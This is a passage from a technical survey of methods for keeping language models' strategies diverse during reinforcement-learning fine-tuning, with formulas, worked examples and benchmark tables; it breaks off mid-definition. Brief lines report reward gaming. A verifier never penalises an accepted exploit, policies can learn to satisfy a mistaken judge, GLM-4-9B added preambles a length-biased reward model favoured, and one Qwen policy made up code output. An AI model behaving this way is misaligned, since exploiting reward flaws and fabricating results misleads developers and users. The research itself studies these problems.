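Penalising failures is harder when answers aren't simply right or wrong. *EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, using a graded reward based on format, similarity to a reference answer and a judge's view of the reasoning. It counted a response as positive if it scored at least its group's average and as negative otherwise. A good answer can therefore be penalised because the others in its group are better.

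EAPO changes the weight on positives during training:

weight on positives = 0.2 × current entropy ÷ initial entropy

The weight on negatives stays fixed. If entropy falls by half, the weight on positives drops to 0.1, which slows further concentration. If entropy doubles, the weight on positives rises to 0.4, which moves the model back towards its better answers.

Entropy stayed stable under EAPO, but it collapsed under GRPO and grew sharply under both negative-only training and a fixed weight of 0.2. EAPO improved quality only slightly. Averaged over four measures of similarity to the reference answer, it scored 0.664, compared with 0.662 for negative-only training, 0.661 for W-REINFORCE and 0.655 for GRPO.

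In a separate set of runs, the fixed weight of 0.2 did slightly better than EAPO on both single-answer measures. GRPO's word-overlap score differed by 0.011 between the two sets of runs, so differences of this size mean little. EAPO's advantage is therefore mainly that it trains more steadily. Zeng and colleagues recommend weighting positives to negatives at about 1:5, based on one of their two datasets. On the other, the best ratio was 1:10 or 1:20, depending on the measure.

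### Choosing the weight on successes

Published weights aren't directly comparable. W-REINFORCE multiplies the raw reward for successes by 0.1 (*AGPO*, 2026), so the balance between failures and successes depends on the success rate. Failures have 90 times the total weight of successes when the model succeeds 10% of the time, ten times at 50%, and equal weight at about 91%. In GRPO and DAPO, the advantages in each group sum to zero before weighting, so a weight of 0.5 on positive advantages gives failures twice the total weight of successes at any success rate. Tang, Zhan and colleagues found that a weight of 0.5 worked best for Qwen2.5-7B-Math.

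*Don't Let Gains FADE* recommends starting with equal total weight on successes and failures, and adding weight to failures only if entropy collapses. Its 7-billion-parameter runs weighted failures two to three times as heavily as successes, and its 32-billion-parameter run weighted them 1.25 times as heavily. In their A3PO method, Tang, Zhan and colleagues instead start with extra weight on likely tokens in failures and unlikely tokens in successes, then gradually remove it, because training collapsed when they left it in place.

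For most developers, it is safer to start with equal weights on successes and failures, and to avoid the risks of heavy penalties until there is a problem to fix. Before adding weight to failures, developers should check that accepted responses are becoming less varied, since entropy can fall simply because the model makes fewer mistakes. A sudden rise in entropy is a reason to put more weight on successes or go back to an earlier checkpoint. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that such a rise consistently accompanied collapse across models and datasets.

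CaSP, a method from Peng and colleagues, adds an extra penalty only when the rejected token was the model's most likely choice, which avoids strengthening the squeezing effect. It also spreads part of the reward for each success over other likely tokens. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it averaged 43.4% pass@1 and 80.5% pass@256, better than both GRPO and W-REINFORCE.

ResRL is designed to reduce the penalty on correct steps inside failed responses. In the failed loop, "total" was a reasonable way to start, but it received the same penalty as the mistake that followed. Lin and colleagues reduce the penalty on tokens whose internal representations resemble those in accepted responses. Compared with W-REINFORCE, this raised average accuracy on mathematics from 52.1% to 57.0% for Qwen3-4B and from 61.9% to 64.7% for Qwen3-8B.

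Heavier penalties also tend to make responses longer, as both Zeng and colleagues and Tang, Zhan and colleagues found. They attribute this to the fact that penalising wrong answers does not favour short correct ones. Developers should allow for the extra compute and check whether responses are reaching the length limit, because the verifier may reject unfinished responses.

### What the penalty cannot reach

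Negative-only training provides less training signal as the model improves. At a 90% success rate, 43% of groups of eight responses contain no failures, and at a 99% success rate, 92% contain none. These groups produce no update, so they don't cause the remaining strategies to drift further, but the model also can't learn from them to prefer a better accepted answer to a worse one.

With a pass/fail verifier, negative-sample reinforcement never penalises a response that the verifier accepts, whether that response is an honest solution or an exploit.

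## Aiming for a spread of good responses instead of one best response

Another way to preserve diversity is to choose a target probability for each response and train the policy to match it. Ordinary RL with a KL penalty already has such a target, and deriving it shows which strategies the penalty can preserve.

### The target behind a KL penalty

With a KL penalty of strength b, training maximises the average reward minus b times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The best possible policy gives each response this probability:

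target probability = reference probability × e^(reward ÷ b) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that any other policy falls short of the best score by exactly b times its KL divergence from this target. Z cancels when one response is compared with another:

target ratio of A to B = reference ratio × e^((reward of A − reward of B) ÷ b)

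Suppose the reference model uses a loop 30% of the time, uses a formula 20% of the time, and makes a mistake the other 50% of the time. The table shows the target when both solutions earn a reward of 1, and when a speed test lowers the loop's reward to 0.9.

| b | Equal rewards: loop / formula / mistake | Loop earns 0.9: loop / formula / mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% / 29% / 27% | 41% / 31% / 28% |
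| 0.25 | 59% / 39% / 2% | 49% / 49% / 2% |
| 0.04 | 60% / 40% / 0% | 11% / 89% / 0% |
| 0.001 | 60% / 40% / 0% | 0% / 100% / 0% |

When the rewards are equal, the loop stays 1.5 times as likely as the formula at every value of b, so a rare solution stays rare. If the formula started at 1% and the loop at 49%, the loop would still be 49 times as likely under the target.

When two responses have different rewards, the ratio of their probabilities depends heavily on b. A reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by 12 at b = 0.04, the value *DeepSeekMath* used, and by about 10^43 at b = 0.001. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because it proves that the target never gives zero probability to a response the reference model can produce, but a response with a probability of 10^−43 will never appear in practice.

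In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue from these ratios that the objective itself causes diversity collapse, even with perfect optimisation. They are right when b is small and rewards differ, or when the reference model already strongly prefers one strategy. But when rewards are equal and the reference model is balanced, the target is also balanced, and is more diverse than the policy that softmax drift produces without a penalty.

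Training may still miss that target because the penalty is so weak. A policy that never produces the formula is 0.51 nats from the 60:40 target, which lowers the reward by only 0.0005 at b = 0.001.

### Rescaling rewards to level the target

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that all good responses have the same target probability. Their method, MARA, picks as its anchor the good response in the batch that the reference model finds most likely. Every good response then earns:

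anchor's reward + b × log(anchor's reference probability ÷ response's reference probability)

With b = 0.1, the loop is the anchor and its reward stays at 1, while the formula's reward becomes 1 + 0.1 × log(1.5), or about 1.04. This bonus exactly offsets the loop's higher starting probability. When rewards are graded, the developer sets a threshold for a good response, and differences in reward above it no longer matter. For pass/fail rewards, MARA has the same target as Gai and colleagues' bonus for unlikely responses when γ equals β.

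In the clearest test, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to output either 1 or 2, with both answers correct. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the base model gave more often. Many MARA runs gave both answers about equally often, with similar accuracy. The KL target doesn't fully explain the collapse in the ordinary runs, because equal rewards should have preserved the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Softmax drift and sampling noise probably explain the rest.

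The gains were smaller on realistic tasks. On open-ended questions, Qwen3-1.7B gave 4.14 distinct answers per prompt with MARA and 3.96 with GRPO, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure. In drug design, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but the two sets of molecules were about equally varied in structure.

MARA equalizes the probabilities of exact responses, not of strategies. If the model can write the loop in a thousand ways and the formula in a hundred, giving every version equal probability makes the loop ten times as likely as the formula. The test with 1 and 2 avoids this problem because each answer has only one wording.

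### Why entropy bonuses also spread probability onto bad responses

An entropy bonus of strength b has the same effect as a KL penalty towards a reference model that assigns every possible response the same probability. The reference probability is then a constant, so the target simplifies to e^(reward ÷ b) ÷ Z. All accepted responses become equally likely, including those that were rare before training.

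All failed responses become equally likely too, and they far outnumber the accepted ones. At b = 0.1, each accepted response is about 22,000 times as likely as each failure. If there are a million failures for every accepted response, failures still make up 98% of the target distribution. Halving b reduces their share to 0.2%, but longer responses can fail in many more ways, so they need a smaller b.

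*TRE* (2026) describes how this happens token by token. A language model chooses from about 150,000 tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point. A bonus that moves a tiny amount of probability to each of them can move a substantial amount in total. If 0.1% of the probability goes to nonsense at every token, a 32-token response has a 3% chance of containing some, and a 512-token response has a 40% chance. In the paper's experiments, the weakest bonus helped over 32 steps but not over 512.

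The usable range of weights for an entropy bonus can be narrow. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a weight of 0.001 was safe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but 0.005 made entropy explode by step 40. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) adds that applying the bonus equally to every token is inefficient because the important choices occur at relatively few tokens, such as those where the model plans its next step. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) proposes a safer bonus that measures entropy over a reduced set of tokens and adjusts the weight during training.

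### Training the policy to match a distribution

Reward maximisation keeps making an accepted response more likely as long as its reward is above average, while a matching objective stops once the response reaches its target probability.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, use a small extra network to estimate log Z for each prompt. For each of eight rollouts, they compute:

gap = log Z + policy log-probability per token − 15 × normalised reward − reference log-probability per token

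Training minimises the square of this gap. The update raises the response's probability if it is below its target (a negative gap) and lowers it if it is above (a positive gap).

Without the division by length, FlowRL's target is the KL-penalty target with b = 1/15. The division gives the reward more weight in longer responses, but accepted responses of equal length keep the same probability ratio as in the reference model. FlowRL can therefore stop a common strategy from becoming even more likely relative to a rare one, but its target doesn't narrow the existing gap.

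In the original experiments, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% across six mathematics benchmarks with FlowRL, 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.6% with FlowRL and 32.5% with GRPO. A judge model rated FlowRL's solutions nearly twice as diverse as PPO's, although its ratings included wrong responses.

However, the GRPO baseline seems weak. On the Minerva benchmark, GRPO lowered the larger model's score from 27.0% to 19.0%. In a later comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that FlowRL averaged 40.2% on mathematics, below GRPO's 42.5%.

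Their own method, DMPO, matches a distribution within each group, so it doesn't need to estimate Z for all possible responses. It works in three steps:

1. Give each rollout a target share of the group, proportional to e^(reward ÷ α).
2. Calculate the policy's share for each rollout from its average log-probability per token.
3. Add the average squared difference between the two shares to GRPO's loss.

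In a group with six loops, one formula and one failure, setting α = 1 gives each accepted rollout a target share of 13.6% and the failure 5.0%. The matching term alone would therefore keep failures fairly common, so GRPO's term has to reduce them. The six loops together have a target share of 81% because the method treats them as separate responses.

Li, Li and colleagues describe DMPO as an approximation to forward KL, a divergence that penalises a policy for missing parts of the target distribution. But every rollout in the group comes from the policy, so the matching term can't restore a strategy that the policy no longer samples.

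They tested DMPO on optimisation puzzles, such as finding a short route through a set of cities, and scored each solution against one from a conventional solver. Invalid solutions scored zero.

| Test | GRPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles in text | 40.1% | 43.9% |
| Puzzles with images | 38.4% | 43.1% |
| Mathematics, average accuracy | 42.5% | 44.5% |

On the image puzzles, the matching term alone scored 38.5%, so the gain came from combining it with GRPO. One form of pass@k training produced valid solutions slightly more often than DMPO, at 62.7% against 61.9%, but scored only 34.8% for quality. These results show that DMPO finds better solutions, but nobody counted strategies to see whether it keeps more of them, and its entropy was lower than GRPO's.

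### Penalising the loss of old responses

The usual KL penalty, reverse KL, averages over responses from the policy. Forward KL averages over responses from the reference model, so it still includes strategies that the policy has almost stopped using.

Suppose the reference model uses the loop 60% of the time and the formula 40%. If the policy uses the formula only 0.1% of the time, reverse KL is 0.50 nats and forward KL is 2.09. If the formula's share falls to 0.0001%, reverse KL rises only to 0.51, while forward KL rises to 4.85.

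Forward KL doesn't make rare strategies more common. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its target also preserves the reference ratio when rewards are equal. When rewards differ, though, the worse strategy keeps a larger share than under reverse KL. If two strategies start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the worse one keeps about 0.5% at b = 0.001, rather than practically nothing. With any fixed penalty, a large enough reward gap can still reduce that share to almost nothing.

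In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use forward KL in a method called DPH-RL. Before training, they sample eight responses to each prompt from the starting model. Prompts that the model nearly always solves go into a "mastered" set, along with its correct responses. The model then trains on the other prompts with ordinary RL and no KL penalty. On the mastered prompts, it learns only to keep giving the saved responses a high probability, with no reward. A second version replaces forward KL with Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and has an upper limit.

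Llama 3.1 8B was trained to write SQL queries and tested on the Bird benchmark, on a different SQL benchmark, Spider, and on mathematics, which it hadn't trained on. Greedy accuracy is the success rate when the model always picks its most likely next token.

| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
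| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

DPH-RL's main advantage was on tasks outside the training data. It kept nearly all of the model's mathematical ability, while GRPO and reverse KL did not. On Bird, reverse KL preserved pass@16 about as well as DPH-RL did, and every method remained below the starting model. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence, because the JS run in the table used a weight of 0.2 and the reverse-KL run used 0.01. With a weight of 0.01, the JS version's pass@16 on Bird was only 68.1%.

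The size of the mastered set controls a trade-off between pass@16 and greedy accuracy. Applying both the divergence and ordinary RL to every prompt gave the highest pass@16 on Bird, 76.6%, but lowered greedy accuracy to 57.4%. Li, Zhou and colleagues recommend including only prompts that the starting model solves in all eight attempts. This rule selected 692 of the 8,958 prompts and gave 61.4% greedy accuracy and 73.5% pass@16.

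A fixed reference can't protect strategies that the model learns during training. *DyJR* instead uses a reference built from recent training responses. It averaged 34.1, compared with 31.7 for the same method with a fixed reference and 31.3 for DPH-RL.

### Optimising under an uncertain reward

Sometimes the developer doesn't know exactly what to reward. A user who asks for a summing function may want a readable loop or a short formula. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) represents this uncertainty with several reward functions and a probability for each. Its method, ROSA, samples n responses, finds the best score under each reward function, and averages those scores, weighted by the probabilities.

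Suppose one reward function accepts only the loop, another accepts only the formula, and the two functions are equally likely. With two responses, a policy that always writes the loop scores 0.5. A policy that uses each solution half the time scores 0.75, the highest possible. Pass@2 with a verifier that accepts both solutions would give both policies a perfect score.

The best policy depends on both the probabilities of the reward functions and the number of attempts, n. If the reward function for the loop has a probability of 90%, the best policy uses the loop 90% of the time with n = 2 but only 58% of the time with n = 8, because more attempts make it worth covering the less likely preference. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues suggest keeping n below twice the number of reward functions, since larger groups make it harder to detect differences between policies near the optimum.

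In the group with six loops, one formula and one failure, ROSA gives the formula an advantage of 0.5 when the two reward functions are equally likely. Each loop gets zero because removing it would leave five others that score just as well. The failure also gets zero because no reward function accepts it. ROSA therefore avoids a major flaw of entropy bonuses, but it leaves many rollouts without a training signal. A variant reduces this problem by replacing the maximum with a smoother average.

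In one experiment, four reward functions each rewarded correct mathematics answers in a different length range. Ordinary training mostly produced answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced answers in all four ranges with the same overall pass@k. In another experiment, eight judges scored answers from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the number of judges that had the right answer was six, three or one. ROSA was more robust than ordinary training and than methods that used the judges' lowest score or subtracted a penalty when they disagreed.

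ROSA needs reward functions that distinguish between the strategies, so the developer has to know before training which differences matter. A single set of unit tests that accepts both the loop and the formula isn't enough. A mistaken judge can also influence the policy, which may learn to produce some responses that satisfy that judge.

### Choosing a target

DPH-RL is a sensible first choice when the starting model already has useful strategies and the main risk is losing them. It needs some sampling before training but no reference model during training. MARA suits a model that rarely produces some of its good responses, and ROSA suits preferences that the developer can write down. The evidence for FlowRL is too mixed to make it a default.

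| Objective | Extra cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| MARA | Reference probabilities for good responses | Accepted responses become longer or more oddly worded |
| Entropy bonus | Very little | Entropy jumps and responses contain nonsense |
| FlowRL | A reference model and a small network | Accuracy drops when rollouts come from an older policy |
| DMPO | Very little | Failures stay common because α is too high |
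| DPH-RL | Eight samples per prompt before training | Pass@k holds steady but greedy accuracy stalls |
| ROSA | Scores from every reward function for every response | Most rollouts have zero advantage, or responses satisfy a mistaken judge |

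## Keeping strategies apart with archives, populations and conditioning

Once a policy has stopped writing the formula, an objective that only rescores rollouts can't reinforce it, because no rollout contains it. To work around this, developers can keep strategies apart by saving examples of each in an archive, training several different policies, or tying each strategy to its own prompt. Much of this work borrows from quality-diversity search, which looks for a good solution of each kind instead of a single best solution.

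### How MAP-Elites works

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, introduced MAP-Elites as a simpler alternative to earlier quality-diversity algorithms. It works as follows:

1. Choose features that distinguish kinds of solution, and divide their range into cells.
2. Generate some solutions, score them, and keep the best one in each cell (the cell's "elite").
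3. Pick an elite and vary it to make a new solution.
4. Score the new solution and find its cell. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it beats the current elite.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the cells for the summing function are loops, formulas and recursive solutions, and shorter code scores higher. A four-line loop replaces a six-line loop. A one-line formula is shorter than either, but it doesn't replace the four-line loop, because solutions compete only within their own cell.

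In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) note that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations to fill its cells. Dividing each of four features into ten ranges, for example, makes 10,000 cells. Vassiliades and Mouret also argue that elites from different cells tend to lie in a small part of the search space. If so, varying one elite is a sensible way to find another.

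### Replaying an archive of past successes

Language models suit this kind of search because they can write variations on request, and an archive of text takes up little space. *ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) builds such an archive before RL begins and keeps training the model on it throughout the run. The paper tests this method on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to write SQL queries from 5,000 questions in the BIRD dataset.

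They built the archive from 1,000 of those questions. The starting model first wrote eight queries per question, and a second language model compiled a list of 24 general approaches, such as "join with filter", from the correct ones. A query's cell depends on its approach and on structural features that a program extracts, such as subqueries. The search then chose an approach missing from a question's archive, showed the starting model a correct query that used a different approach, and prompted it to write one that used the missing approach. If the new query returned the right result, it went into the cell for the approach it actually used, replacing a query already there only if it was shorter.

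After 72,000 attempts, the number of filled cells had risen from 1,132 to 2,708. Moussa and colleagues kept 1,500 solutions, which covered 780 questions. Each training step combined ordinary GRPO with 128 archived solutions:

loss = 0.95 × GRPO loss + 0.05 × average negative log-probability per token of the archived solutions

Sampling rotates across questions and their cells, so a question with many elites doesn't dominate. Over 100 steps, each archived solution appeared about 8.5 times on average.

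Two variants show which parts of the method matter. One trained on the archive first and then ran GRPO without replay. The other replayed 1,500 correct solutions that the starting model produced by ordinary sampling.

| Training on BIRD | Pass@1 | Pass@128 | Distinct correct strategies in 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive first, then GRPO alone | 56.9% | 68.5% | 3.0 |
| GRPO with replay of ordinary samples | 51.7% | 75.6% | 7.4 |
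| EliteReplay | 52.5% | 74.8% | 9.1 |

GRPO without any archive reached 67.9% pass@128 and also produced 3.0 strategies, so training on the archive beforehand had almost no lasting effect. Most of the benefit came from continuing the replay. The search added 1.7 strategies but didn't improve pass@128. Both replay methods had a lower pass@1 than the variant that stopped using the archive.

EliteReplay kept 62% of the starting model's correct strategies, while GRPO and three methods meant to preserve diversity or improve pass@k kept 34% to 39%. One of the three, DPH-RL with forward KL, in this test protected a single saved response for each of 301 questions that the model already solved reliably.

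These counts treat a strategy that appears once in 128 samples the same as one that appears 60 times. With 16 samples, EliteReplay produced 3.0 strategies and ordinary replay 2.4. The counts also use structural features similar to those that define the archive's cells, which may favour EliteReplay.

A test on ambiguous questions avoids both problems. Each question had two valid readings, and Moussa and colleagues checked whether 128 samples included a correct query for both. EliteReplay covered both readings 27.0% of the time, compared with 14.2% for the next best trained model and 4.2% for GRPO. It therefore retained some useful diversity, but less than the starting model, which covered both readings 37.0% of the time. All of these results come from one model trained on one kind of task.

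### Replaying only what training has suppressed

Constant replay can limit a model's progress if the model keeps imitating solutions it was never at risk of losing. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) replay a saved solution only when RL has made it less likely than it was under the starting model.

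They first used a toy model to test whether rare strategies recover by themselves. It had 300 possible responses, including two sets, each representing a strategy, that earned equal reward. In 92.4% of 900 runs, one of the two strategies became so rare that it would appear less than once per group of rollouts on average. Only 2.6% of those strategies rose back above that level within 200 updates. The toy responses share no parameters, so recovery may be easier in a real language model.

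For the real experiments, they sampled 128 responses to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, then chose up to three correct responses per problem whose embeddings were far apart. This method doesn't require anyone to name the strategies, but embeddings can also separate solutions that differ only in wording.

During training, a gate controls how strongly each saved solution affects the update:

gate = 1 − e^(−d), or 0 if d is negative

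Here d is the average fall in the log-probability of the solution's tokens since RL began. If a typical token has become half as likely, the gate is 0.5. If the tokens have become more likely, the gate is 0 and the solution has no effect. The same formula gives each token its own weight, which concentrates the correction on the tokens that training has suppressed most.

Averaging over tokens makes the gate slow to open for long solutions. If d is 0.05, a 200-token solution has become about 22,000 times less likely, but its gate is only 0.049. The correction still seems to have been strong enough. Li, Galhotra and Cardie counted a solution as forgotten if it had become at least ten times less likely, and with adaptive replay the model forgot only 0% to 4% of the correct solutions they checked. The checked solutions included some to problems the model hadn't trained on.

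The next table shows average pass@1 and pass@8, in per cent, on six mathematics benchmarks. R1-Zero-Div adds an entropy bonus to accepted responses, and DQO is the determinant-based diversity bonus.

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 / 44.2 | 36.7 / 59.9 |
| GRPO | 24.8 / 45.4 | 37.9 / 60.2 |
| R1-Zero-Div | 5.3 / 18.9 | 38.5 / 59.1 |
| DQO | 14.7 / 29.8 | 33.0 / 56.4 |
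| GRPO with constant replay | 21.7 / 45.3 | 37.6 / 59.3 |
| Adaptive replay | 24.9 / 46.9 | 41.2 / 61.1 |

R1-Zero-Div and DQO both raised entropy substantially without a matching improvement in reasoning. The smaller model trained with R1-Zero-Div almost never repeated an equation across its responses, but it solved only a quarter as many problems as it had before training. R1-Zero-Div gave its bonus only to responses accepted as correct, but this didn't prevent the decline. Both methods used their recommended settings, and better-tuned weights might have done less harm.

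Adaptive replay's advantage over GRPO is less certain than the averages suggest. One benchmark, AMC, has only 40 problems but counts for a sixth of the average. Solving two more AMC problems accounts for nearly all of the larger model's gain in pass@8, and solving three more accounts for most of the smaller model's. The evidence that adaptive replay prevents forgetting is stronger than the evidence that it improves reasoning.

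Removing the gate from the larger model's replay raised diversity but cut pass@1 from 41.2% to 38.5%, because the policy barely changed from its starting point. EliteReplay has no gate and avoided this problem, probably because its replay weight was 0.05, while Li, Galhotra and Cardie used 1. A developer can therefore start with a small constant weight and add a gate only if learning stalls.

### Training policies that repel each other

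An archive can store a whole policy in each cell, but this becomes costly when every policy is a large neural network. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a small population instead. In their method, RePPO, each policy has a quality, which is its expected reward, and a list of numbers describing its behaviour. The method starts from this score for the population:

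score = sum of all qualities − sum over pairs of √(quality of A × quality of B) × e^(−distance² ÷ ℓ²)

The distance is between the two policies' behaviours, and ℓ sets how close those behaviours must be for the penalty to matter. Two policies of quality 1 score 2 − 1 = 1 if they are identical, the same as one alone, and almost 2 if they behave very differently.

This score can also favour bad policies. A policy of quality 0.1 that behaves very differently from a perfect one brings the total to 1.1, which beats two perfect copies. The gradient has the same problem. With five identical policies, the weight on each one's task reward is 1 − 4/2 = −1, so training would make them worse at the task. Hedayatian and colleagues found that negative weights made training unstable, so RePPO fixes the task weight at 1:

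advantage = task advantage + sum over features of (repulsion weight × that feature's advantage)

The repulsion weights point away from nearby policies, especially good ones. If one policy writes slightly more code than the others, it gets a bonus for writing even more, while its neighbours get a bonus for writing less. A cap on the weights keeps the bonus from outweighing the task reward.

In the language-model experiment, they trained five policies from each of two models on mathematics problems. Each policy was a small set of added weights on a shared, frozen model. The behaviour features were the amounts of Python code, explicit checking, mathematical notation and list-style formatting. Incorrect solutions received a neutral value on every feature, so a policy couldn't earn the bonus by making unusual mistakes. For comparison, they trained five policies in the same way without repulsion.

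| Model and training | Pass@1 | Effective number of styles | Population pass@40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, independent | 42.3% | 1.04 | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RePPO | 41.3% | 1.85 | 71.5% |
| Granite-4.1-3B, independent | 56.0% | 1.03 | 79.3% |
| Granite-4.1-3B, RePPO | 55.0% | 2.57 | 79.1% |

Repulsion created distinct styles and lowered pass@1 by about one point, but the population as a whole solved almost the same share of problems. Hedayatian and colleagues acknowledge that the differences were mostly in presentation. One Qwen policy put code in 92% of its solutions, almost always after solving the problem in prose. It couldn't run the code, so it made up the output, which was right only about half the time.

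The same method found a better strategy in the Atari game Seaquest, where one of the features was the depth of the player's submarine. Independently trained policies stayed near the sea floor, but in four of five RePPO populations, the best policy stayed just below the surface and outscored every independent one. Depth affects how the game is played, unlike the formatting of a mathematics solution, which has little to do with how the problem is solved.

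RePPO's five policies need little extra storage, because each one adds about 35 million parameters to the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. But each policy needs its own rollouts and its own critic, a network that predicts rewards. The five policies together generated 512,000 solutions per base model, five times as many as a single policy trained the same way.

### Population-based training at larger scale

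Population-based training usually refers to a different method, which trains several models in parallel, replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones, and changes their training settings. It has worked at large scale in games, including StarCraft II. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) describes it as little used in the later training of language models and presents one of the first systematic studies of its use there.

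Each population had eight models with 4 or 9 billion parameters. Each model trained on four Nvidia B200 GPUs for 66 to 90 hours, or 2,112 to 2,880 GPU-hours per population. The populations outperformed eight independent runs with the same compute on puzzles, general reasoning and two tests of agents that use software tools.

This substantial experiment does not test whether a population can preserve different strategies. The method selects models only by validation score, and copying a better model's weights over a worse one's erases the worse model's strategy. Xu and colleagues replace only models that lag well behind, partly because frequent copying reduces diversity. Whether population training that rewards different strategies would work at this scale remains untested.

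### Giving one policy several roles

A single policy can behave like a population if its prompt specifies which member to act as. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA, which adds a role such as "You are role 1" or "You are role 2" to the system prompt. The roles have no descriptions, so the model has to learn how they differ.

For each training prompt, the model writes one response in each of six roles. A response's reward is:

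reward = quality reward + gate × distance to the most similar other response − penalties

The gate is 1 if a reward model scores the response above a threshold for that prompt and 0 otherwise. The threshold comes from the scores of five responses by the starting model. The penalties cover excessive length, language switching and formatting errors. Comparing each response with its nearest neighbour stops roles from sharing an answer. For example, if six responses form three identical pairs, their average distance may be large, but each response's nearest-neighbour distance is zero.

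On a held-out set of open-ended questions, MoDA raised the average embedding distance between Qwen3-8B's responses from 0.13 to 0.48. Without role prompts, the model's average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, but only from 75.8% to 76.8% with its reasoning mode on. Training accounted for much of the diversity, because the trained model's responses were 77% more diverse than the untrained model's with the same role prompts.

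The examples are less impressive than the averages. When prompted for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the starting model gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's roles gave six different books, but four had "night" in the title, and some were odd choices for such a list. On another benchmark of open-ended prompts, the reasoning version became far more diverse, but its quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

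The quality gate also depends on the reward model. *Forty Shades of Blue* also applied MoDA to GLM-4-9B, which learned to add unnecessary preambles because the reward model tended to favour long responses. Removing the preambles raised GLM-4-9B's quality score by about 20%. None of the experiments tested whether the roles use different methods on problems with a single right answer.

### Defining strategies by how they learn

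Mesh Learning also gives one policy several prompts, but each prompt names a method for solving the problem. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, start from a definition of strategy that doesn't depend on wording. A training step on rollout j also changes the probability of rollout i, approximately as follows:

change in log-probability of i = learning rate × advantage of j × K

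K is the dot product of two rollouts' log-probability gradients. If it is positive, reinforcing one rollout makes the other more likely too. Two rollouts belong to the same strategy if K is positive between them and they respond almost identically to updates on every other rollout in the sample. Two loops with different variable names should meet this test, while a loop and a formula should not.

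Huang and colleagues tested the definition on correct mathematics solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A second language model labelled the method used in each solution. K was much higher for pairs of solutions that used the same method than for pairs that used different methods, where it was close to zero or negative. Human-readable methods are therefore a reasonable stand-in for strategies under this definition.

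Their first theorem states that GRPO, DAPO and a related method, GSPO, concentrate nearly all the probability for a prompt on one strategy, with high probability. It rests on several assumptions:

- Accuracy stays strictly between 0% and 100%.
- The training and test sets are large and come from the same distribution.
- The policy generates new rollouts after every update.
- The learning rate is tiny compared with the clipping limit, and responses are long but much shorter than 1 divided by the learning rate.

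Common settings, such as a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with 1,000-token responses, meet the last condition. But many developers make several updates on each batch of rollouts, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The result is much stronger than the drift in the toy model of the loop and the formula, where a ratio of 12.8 to 1 required a 99.9% success rate. The other strategies may still survive. GRPO produced three correct strategies per question in the SQL experiment, which is compatible with the theorem if two of them were rare.

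A second theorem shows that the number of strategies a model needs across a test set grows with its accuracy. Huang and colleagues combine the two results to argue that accuracy sometimes collapses late in training because RL removes strategies until too few remain to support it. The second theorem leaves out a constant factor, so it can't predict when a collapse will happen. It also doesn't apply to multiple-choice tests, where different questions share the same few answers, and accuracy on one such test didn't collapse in their runs.

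Narrowing doesn't always lead to such a collapse. In the runs by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 kept rising while pass@256 fell. The explanation is most plausible when different prompts need different strategies, as in Liu's analysis.

A third theorem shows that a fixed Jensen–Shannon penalty has the same weakness as a KL penalty. When the reward gap is large enough relative to the penalty's strength, the optimal policy uses the best strategy almost all the time. The theorem doesn't show that these penalties fail when rewards are equal, because the gap is then zero.

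### An early warning of collapse

Computing the full gradient of every rollout would be too expensive during training. Huang and colleagues instead use v, the gradient of a rollout's log-probability with respect to the model's output logits, which is available from the rollout itself. Their Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI) for a group is:

MEI = squared length of the sum of all v ÷ sum of the squared lengths of each v

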